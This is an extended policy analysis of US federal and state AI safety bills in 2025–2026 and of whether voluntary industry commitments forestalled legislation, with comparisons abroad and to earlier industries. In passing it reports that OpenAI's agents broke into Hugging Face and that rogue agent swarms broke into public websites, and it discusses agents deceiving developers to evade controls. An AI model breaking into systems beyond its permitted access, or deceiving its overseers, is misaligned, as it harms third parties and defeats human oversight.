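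Other members wrote narrower bills. In June, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS. In July, Senator Warner introduced a testing bill that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

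### The alarm of September 2026

The summer's incidents, especially the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had already worried members of Congress. In early September, people inside the companies added to the alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, after the leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

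Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their year-old bill. They cited the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites and added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By then members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

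On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals, including Alex Bores, sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They called the companies' recent promises of transparency "a step forward", but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules.

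On 15 September, two weeks before the accord existed, Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Johnson has more control than anyone over what reaches the House floor, so this is the clearest case of a politician with power over a bill's fate using voluntary action as an argument against a law. He also warned that a moratorium on AI would make America lose its lead over China, although neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was a moratorium.

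That week, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". His argument had little to do with promises. It implied that neither a new statute nor an accord was necessary, but he signed the accord fifteen days later.

Some Republicans thought voluntary practice could lead to law. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which "we could codify some of them". Hawley, who had a bill ready, said it was good that the administration was already doing some testing informally, but he wanted "a little more process around it".

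### Talks on a duty of care

Many people in Washington expected any law in 2026 to come from talks between Thune (now the Senate majority leader), Klobuchar and Ted Cruz (the chair of the Commerce Committee). Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called their bill the one most likely to lead to action that year.

The bill would have placed a duty of care on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. If a company's tests showed that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the company released it with no safeguards, officials could demand to know what precautions it took and why it thought them sufficient. Rozen reports that the senators were considering giving this power to the commerce secretary, who could also send government auditors to test the products. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable",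 though most of the bill's strength would depend on that definition.

The draft might also have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could have challenged that decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The same part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. These details come from aides and lobbyists because the senators had not published any text.

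On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. The next day, she reported disagreements over how far it should go. By 29 September, the talks had stalled and Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was "frustrated by that."

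One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Critics usually make this complaint about voluntary commitments, but this bill would have been binding. The criticism had merit, because a statute that requires companies to be reasonable but lets them do the testing leaves them with much of the discretion they have now.

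The argument over self-policing may have affected this bill more than any other, though its effect was the opposite of forestalling regulation, since it gave people who wanted a strong law a reason to oppose a weak one. It is unclear how much this contributed to the breakdown. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected both to a "light-touch" approach and to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and either objection could have been enough.

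The accord didn't cause the standstill. Semafor published its report at 4:43 a.m. on 29 September, hours before Trump and the executives signed. But Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, so a Republican negotiator might have slowed down to see what the meeting produced, though no report suggests that anyone did. Before the August recess, Cruz had also cancelled a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

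### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Later that day Warner asked the Senate to pass a new bill by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call lists its main provisions:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
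- Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible", although it would give the government more than twice as long with each model as his July bill would. He argued mainly that the bill was urgent, saying that no member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress could stand still. It was his co-sponsor, Brian Schatz, who attacked voluntary regulation. In a question about companies nearing their share sales, Schatz treated relying on their promises as the alternative to the bill, so that voting against it would mean trusting the companies.

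Cruz wanted less power for the new board, a role for judges and an answer to the state laws. He also objected to the procedure, saying that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that both parties had to be involved. None of these objections depended on whether the accord was adequate, or on companies having promised anything at all.

Cruz's stated reasons fit his earlier conduct, since the draft he had been negotiating for weeks already gave the courts a role and overrode some state laws. The timing also suggests that the accord didn't cause his objection. According to Roll Call, Warner made his request earlier on Tuesday and the White House released the text later that day, so Cruz may have objected before the public could read it. He might still privately have felt that the White House ceremony eased the pressure on him.

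The episode also doesn't show what the Senate as a whole thought, because Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. Warner probably expected an objection, since he was asking for a far-reaching law with no committee vote just before the Senate left for the election. His request was partly position-taking, because it put Cruz's opposition on record five weeks before election day. The Senate did pass two of Warner's less contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

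Even a milder bill had failed the same way two weeks earlier. John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What happened by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, with no vote |
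| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | No vote before the House left for the election |
| Duty of care | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks stalled before the accord |
| Kill switch controlled by companies | Kennedy (R) | Blocked by Paul on 16 September |
| AI Safety Board and 45-day access | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |

### From the accord to December

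Senators who wanted a law kept pushing for one after the accord. On 30 September, the day after the ceremony, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents and promoted a planned bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "They're a product," he said of the agents. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, took the ceremony as a reason to legislate. He told the hearing that AI safety could not rest on "voluntary commitments from these different companies" and that someone had to make sure these were "not just empty declarations", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

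The Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly talked about issues other than the accord. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and options for incident reporting. They could justify caution about new rules without the accord, because the argument about competition with China was much older.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law already offers some routes to accountability, including the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices and state laws that let people sue for injuries. But many hacking laws require proof of intent, which is a problem when an AI agent did the hacking. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make developers pay for damage even if nobody can prove they were careless. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests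 AI models for deception, wanted mandatory evaluations during development and while companies use models internally, because testing only before release would miss problems that arise at those stages.

In October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and within days Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that they had begun preparing a series of AI bills. A month later, they were still arguing that the speed of AI development made action necessary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

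Lawmakers also had to decide which committee would handle AI. Before the election, Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Representative Foster was also leading a push for a House committee. A single committee could settle questions that existing committees might otherwise fight over. But the chairs of those committees would lose some power, and a committee that could only hold hearings would not move a bill closer to a vote.

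### Why none of the bills passed

Trump's opposition explains much of what happened to the bills. Rozen wrote that even a bill that passed Congress was unlikely to become law, because the president had suggested that he wouldn't sign one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a Republican leader who scheduled a vote would have spent time on a bill that would probably fail and embarrassed the president just before an election. Still, Thune kept negotiating after Trump's "hoax" post, and told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. The veto threat also doesn't explain why Democrats and Republicans disagreed over what the bill should say.

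The dispute over federal preemption of state laws explains what happened to some of the bills. Cruz would not accept national standards that left state laws in place. The organisations behind the September letter did not want Congress to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", and Cantwell took a similar view. Democrats might give up the state laws for a strict enough federal law, but Republicans who wanted light regulation would have little reason to vote for it. The dispute began before the accord, and people on both sides openly called it an obstacle.

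The sponsors also disagreed about which agency should lead, which complicated things further. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, Lieu chose Homeland Security for shutdowns, and Warner moved from the NSA in July to the Commerce Department in September. Trahan also preferred the Commerce Department, where the public could see officials' work, to an agency "buried inside the national security apparatus". The choice of agency affects which members of Congress will oversee it later, so members have reasons to fight over it that have nothing to do with AI.

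Cruz's committee was the main bottleneck in the Senate. It had held the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for a year, and the duty-of-care bill could not advance without it. Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents in a subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which suggests he had few other venues.

The shortage of time explains why nothing passed in the last two weeks of September, but not why the committee had done so little in the year before. The House was leaving for six weeks, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the lack of time and other priorities. Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. But congressional leaders set the calendar, and Johnson could have kept the House in session. Schatz wanted the Senate to come back early if there was a catastrophe. On 15 September, at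 the height of the alarm, Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch.

Lobbying is the hardest of these explanations to test, partly because companies were publicly asking for rules. Trump complained that no industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and wanted a law that "materially raises the safety bar". Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing, and the company said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about the only bill the majority leader supported. A company can sincerely want a law and still help defeat each bill proposed, and outsiders would need records of the companies' meetings with members to know whether any company did this.

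The incidents, by contrast, gave Hawley and Blumenthal a new argument and helped bring Republicans and Democrats together on several bills. Solender points out that Congress still tends to pass large bipartisan laws after crises, as it did on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns following the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. The AI incidents were alarming but small by comparison. Most voters had not lost a job or a relative to a rogue agent, or worried much about one, so members could go home to campaign without having passed anything.

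### Whether the accord forestalled a bill

To show that the accord prevented a law, researchers would need evidence that somebody with influence over a bill acted differently because of it.

| Evidence that would support forestalling | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| A member who was open to a bill drops it and cites the accord | No known example |
| A leader cancels a planned vote after the signing | No known example, and the main Senate talks had already stalled |
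| Messages or lobbying papers present the accord as a reason to wait | None published |
| Bills on audits lose sponsors, while bills on AI risks outside the accord keep theirs | No published comparison |

Johnson comes closest, because on the day of the accord he praised the companies' "statement of principles" instead of describing a bill. But he had already said two weeks earlier that companies could regulate themselves. Being able to cite the accord probably made it easier for him to defend doing nothing, but it doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

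The accord also could have done little to stop a safety law in the short run. If, on the morning of 29 September, such a law had, say, a 5% chance of passing in 2026, the accord could have lowered that chance by at most 5 percentage points. It could have had a larger effect on bills in the next Congress, which had more time. Trump's opposition also makes the accord's effect harder to judge. A president who dislikes regulation has a reason both to threaten a veto and to hold a signing ceremony with the companies, so that dislike may explain both the accord and the lack of a law, without either having caused the other.

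The accord may have had an effect that left no evidence, since a committee chair can quietly lose interest in a bill, or a senator can decide not to sponsor one, without leaving a record. An effect from the older arrangements is even harder to rule out. The 2023 commitments could have reassured people gradually over three years, so there is no single date around which to look for a change.

A better test will come in 2027, when Democrats will run the committees and set the calendar. Trump will still have his veto, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. If a bill requiring outside audits reaches the floor, Republicans who oppose it will have to explain why. Some may repeat Cruz's objections about state laws and the power of federal agencies. If others say that companies already hire auditors under the accord, that would be the first direct evidence of forestalling. The evidence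 would be stronger if those members had supported a similar bill before September 2026.

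## What happened in US states, other countries and earlier industries

While bills stalled in Congress, three states turned AI companies' own safety practices into legal duties: California in 2025, New York at the end of that year and Illinois in July 2026. Abroad, a Canadian bill died while a voluntary code was in place, British ministers kept postponing a promised law, and the European Union built a voluntary code into a binding law. Because the outcomes differ, more can be learned about the effect of voluntary promises from these cases than from Congress.

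### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a frontier AI law in September 2023. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* describes a plan to make AI labs practise "responsible scaling", the phrase Anthropic used that month for its own safety policy. His full bill, SB 1047, followed in 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train.

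Senator Scott Wiener argued that the bill asked for little that was new. In his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he called it a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". When OpenAI objected, he replied that the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

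He was partly right. Companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights, and several had promised in Seoul not to release a model whose risks they couldn't control. But neither set of promises included a way to shut a model down completely, an annual outside audit, or fines. Much of the industry's criticism was about such additions. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) objected to the shutdown duty, to background checks on data centre customers, and to liability for models that other people had altered. It compared this liability to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

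Wiener saw the voluntary commitments as evidence that companies could comply with his bill, but opponents cited them as part of their case that California didn't need it. The Chamber and its allies said that many of their members had signed the White House commitments because they wanted a national approach. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) listed the commitments among the federal efforts already under way and said that they reinforced its existing practices. It mainly argued that Washington had the expertise to deal with national security risks and that state laws would create a patchwork.

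Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He didn't mention the companies' voluntary commitments, although he cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. The industry had used those commitments to argue for a veto, but nothing in the message suggests that this argument persuaded him.

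Senator Scott Wiener then changed his emphasis. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said that such promises were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". This was consistent with his earlier argument, since a sensible promise may still need enforcing.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

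After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state "trust but verify" what companies said about safety. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an analysis of both bills by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

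| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Earlier voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training begins | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Yes, in Seoul |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban beyond the developer's own plan | Yes, in Seoul, for extreme cases |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No duty | No |
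| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Outside red-teaming only |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Information sharing, with no deadline |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | None |

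SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first offence involving a model that cost $500 million in computing to train. SB 53 lowers that maximum to $1 million, but it keeps protection for whistleblowers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The bill also became weaker in the legislature. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed annual audits starting in 2030, which would have given the auditing industry time to develop. Legislators dropped the audits before the final vote and raised the annual revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that the original draft had a maximum fine of $10 million.

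A less visible change concerned stolen models. The July text would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Under the final law, such access counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the theft of a model does not by itself trigger a report.

Senator Scott Wiener and his allies again said they were codifying what companies had promised. *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, argued that doing so would create "a level playing field". The bill's sponsors told legislators that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The legislature included a version of this argument in the law, crediting the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice but finding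 that their reporting is not always "consistent and sufficient".

The companies' replies differed more than they had in 2024. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company also warned that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

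In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary signature would then have replaced a state duty. The legislature accepted only a narrow version, for incident reports. State officials may accept a federal standard in place of California's if it is at least as strict, and a company that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it breaks California law.

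Some trade groups opposed even the milder bill, SB 53. In a 2024 letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a coalition urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 and offered to support a state order or bill the next year, perhaps one based on new federal safety standards. By September 2025 both CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce were listed as opponents of SB 53. That bill wasn't quite the one the coalition had described, but a legislator would be wise to discount such offers.

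### Whether codification won votes or limited the law

Wiener made the same claim about both bills, so the claim can't explain why one failed and the other passed. The second bill imposed different duties, and the politics had also changed. Newsom could hardly dismiss recommendations from experts he had appointed, and Anthropic's endorsement made it harder to argue that the rules were impossible to follow. The Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 in May 2025 is poor evidence that writing voluntary commitments into law was popular, because the bill didn't yet contain the rules on safety frameworks.

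Writing voluntary commitments into law probably won support, but mainly by keeping the law close to what the largest companies were already doing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles of AI governance.

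This somewhat understates what SB 53 does, because a large developer must also follow its published plan. Suppose a developer's plan promises eight weeks of testing for each new model. If it tests a model for only two weeks, the state can fine the developer. But the developer can change the plan to two weeks if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly but does much less to stop it from weakening the promise.

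The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to commit to less in the plan. Anthropic now has two documents, a compliance framework for SB 53 and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law. Anthropic says the law ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That protection is strongest for commitments in a company's compliance framework.

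Requiring companies to do what they have promised can still change their conduct. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights, the area where companies scored lowest in the audit by Wang and colleagues. But developers may redact details for security reasons, and several of the companies that scored zero in that area are probably too small or too far from the frontier for this duty to apply.

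In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the incident showed how narrow SB 53's reporting rule is. No one is known to have been injured. Unless the damage reached $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

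California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Older consumer laws also forbid deception, so the lawsuit doesn't by itself show that California needed SB 53.

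### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

While Governor Kathy Hochul was considering the RAISE Act, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the EU's code of practice. In Gounardes (2025), *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, the bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, said the signatures proved that companies had been lying when they called such safeguards impossible. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had used its decision to sign the same code to argue that California should exempt it from state rules. The signatures do support the sponsors' claim that the safeguards are feasible, but a company that can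 follow one set of rules may still find it costly to follow three slightly different ones.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments lowered the fines, but the act requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. California's law gave New York a model but also made stricter rules harder to enact, because Hochul could now ask why New York should demand more.

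*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. The Springfield Business Journal instead describes New York's law as requiring a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. In both accounts, the law does not require annual audits.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit and stronger channels for whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect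 in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Daily Herald reported that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

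The Illinois law suggests that codification can go beyond what companies already do. Once two states had made safety frameworks compulsory, a third could add one more duty without repeating the whole argument. California also passed two more laws in 2026. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, LaCasse reports. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer may find it simplest to follow the strictest of the three states' laws everywhere.

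When six executives promised Trump in the September 2026 accord that they would hire outside auditors, Illinois had already made annual audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028. The law would therefore soon require part of what they promised voluntarily, although the accord's auditors have a broader task because they assess the controls themselves. The legislators who wrote the three state laws still saw a use for voluntary promises, since they went on to propose a safety pact among the companies, as the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener announced.

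### Canada and Britain

In September 2023 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or run advanced generative AI. He presented it as a bridge until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which he had introduced in Parliament in June 2022, came into force. Tobi Lütke, head of the Canadian technology company Shopify, refused to support even the voluntary code and said that Canada needed builders more than referees.

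The act never came into force. It was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which killed every unfinished government bill. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a replacement, so the voluntary code, meant as a temporary measure, was still in place with no bill to follow it.

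The bill failed after the code was introduced, but there is little evidence that the code caused the failure. The suspension of Parliament would have killed the bill with or without a code. Critics also thought the bill left too much for officials to decide later, and complained that the government had hardly consulted anyone before writing it. The code may have made the long delay in committee easier to accept, but nobody has produced a minister's note or a legislator's statement to that effect.

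British ministers have been unusually frank about the weakness of self-regulation. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". In the same speech he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it couldn't write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. He set up a government institute to test models, and companies gave it access voluntarily.

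The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary testing agreements were working well and that he would make them legally binding within a year. Ministers then reportedly held the bill back to see what the new Trump administration would do. By June 2025 they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for another session of Parliament. The promised law had not appeared by the end of 2025.

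Kyle's argument for codification may have made the delay easier, because if voluntary agreements are working well, another year without a law seems to do little harm. A minister who said that companies were breaking their agreements would have found it harder to wait. But relations with Washington and the quarrel over copyright are enough to explain the delay, and they are the reasons given in reports at the time.

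### The European Union's code within a law

The EU also began with a stopgap. In May 2023 Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said after meeting Google's chief executive that Europe couldn't wait until the act applied, and proposed a voluntary pact in the meantime. But the act was much closer to passing than Canada's legislation was.

European governments nearly replaced part of the EU's AI Act with promises from companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the makers of general-purpose models, who would follow codes of conduct with no penalties at first. The European Parliament refused to leave these models out of the binding rules, and the final act of 2024 imposes duties on all their makers. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect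 their models from theft.

In July 2025 the European Commission published the code of practice, which explains how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, and others must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

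The law still applied to Meta after it refused to sign the code. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American accord, by contrast, places no duties on a company that stays out. The European code keeps the flexibility that people often praise in voluntary schemes, because it is easier to revise than the act and companies may propose their own methods.

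Under the European arrangement, companies give their safety plans to regulators in private, whereas SB 53 makes them publish theirs, as Wiener's office pointed out. European voters therefore have to trust the Commission to check what companies have promised.

The EU case shows that voluntary promises don't always prevent a law, even when three large governments want them to. It is weaker evidence on whether the code helped the act to pass, because the act's duties came before the code. The code's long list of signatories is also weak evidence of what companies would have promised freely, because they signed knowing that a regulator would soon be able to fine them.

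### Online political advertisements in the United States

After Russian groups bought political advertisements on Facebook during the 2016 election, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017. It would have extended the disclosure rules for political ads on television and radio to the internet and made large platforms keep a public file of the ads and their buyers. Within days, Twitter and Facebook announced their own transparency measures. Both companies endorsed the bill in April 2018, and Facebook opened a public archive of political ads the next month, but Congress never passed the act.

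Axios counts digital political advertising among the areas where promises of self-regulation "lead to bills dying". The timing is consistent with this, since the platforms acted when a bill threatened them. Their archives also dealt with part of the problem that the bill was meant to solve. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* make it plausible that such measures lower the demand for a law.

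But the act would probably have struggled even if the platforms had promised nothing. Democrats put its provisions into much larger election bills, which passed the House in 2019 and 2021. Senate Republicans opposed those bills for reasons that had little to do with Facebook, such as federal control over how states run elections. The evidence shows that the act stalled after the platforms made their promises, and at most that the promises contributed.

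The EU offers a rough comparison. Several of the same platforms signed an EU code in 2018 that included promises on political ads. The EU judged the results inadequate and passed a binding regulation in 2024. Google and Meta then stopped selling political ads in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. Similar promises by the same companies came before a law in the EU and a bill that failed in the US, so the promises alone can't have determined the outcome.

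The case also shows supporters of codification that a company's backing may not be enough to pass a bill. The Honest Ads Act would have required much of what Facebook was already building, and Facebook supported it, but the bill didn't get past the Senate. Anthropic later gave SB 53 similar support, which helped the bill in California.

Anyone could search Facebook's archive for a missing advertisement, and researchers did find gaps, but nobody outside a frontier AI developer can look up whether it has run its safety tests properly. A weak promise about AI could therefore reassure people for longer. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems is hard to hide from the victim, and incidents like that can revive demand for a law faster than a gap in an archive can.

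### German industry's climate declaration

The German case comes closest to an open bargain. In the early 1990s Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government was considering an energy tax and a rule requiring factories to use their waste heat. In March 1995, shortly before Berlin hosted the first United Nations climate conference, German industry associations declared that they would try to cut their specific carbon dioxide emissions by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. They expected the government to hold back on new rules and taxes in return. The government agreed to give voluntary action priority and shelved both plans.

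"Specific" emissions are emissions per unit of output. If a steelmaker cuts its emissions per tonne by 20% but doubles its production, its total emissions rise by 60%. In 1996 the associations made the target firmer, moved the starting point to 1990 and accepted monitoring by an outside economic research institute. The new starting point made the target easier to meet, because the closure and modernisation of inefficient East German factories after reunification would count towards it. Critics argued that industry had promised little more than would have happened anyway.

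The evidence that the promise led the government to shelve its plans is stronger here than in the other cases. Industry said what it wanted in return and the government agreed, so the evidence isn't limited to timing. It is uncertain whether Germany would otherwise have adopted the tax in 1995. Plans for a common European energy tax had already stalled, and many in Kohl's coalition feared that a national one would drive factories abroad. If the government already wanted to drop the tax, the declaration would have given it a respectable reason to do so.

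Industry avoided the tax for about four years. After Kohl lost the 1998 election, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced higher energy taxes in April 1999, with reduced rates for manufacturers. The declaration may have delayed the law and softened it for industry, but it didn't stop a new government from passing it.

Two differences limit how far the German example applies to AI. German industry promised a numerical target that an outside institute could check against fuel records, but there is no agreed measure of how much safer an audit makes a frontier model. Kohl also led a parliamentary majority, so he could largely deliver on an offer not to legislate, whereas Trump controls neither Congress nor the states.
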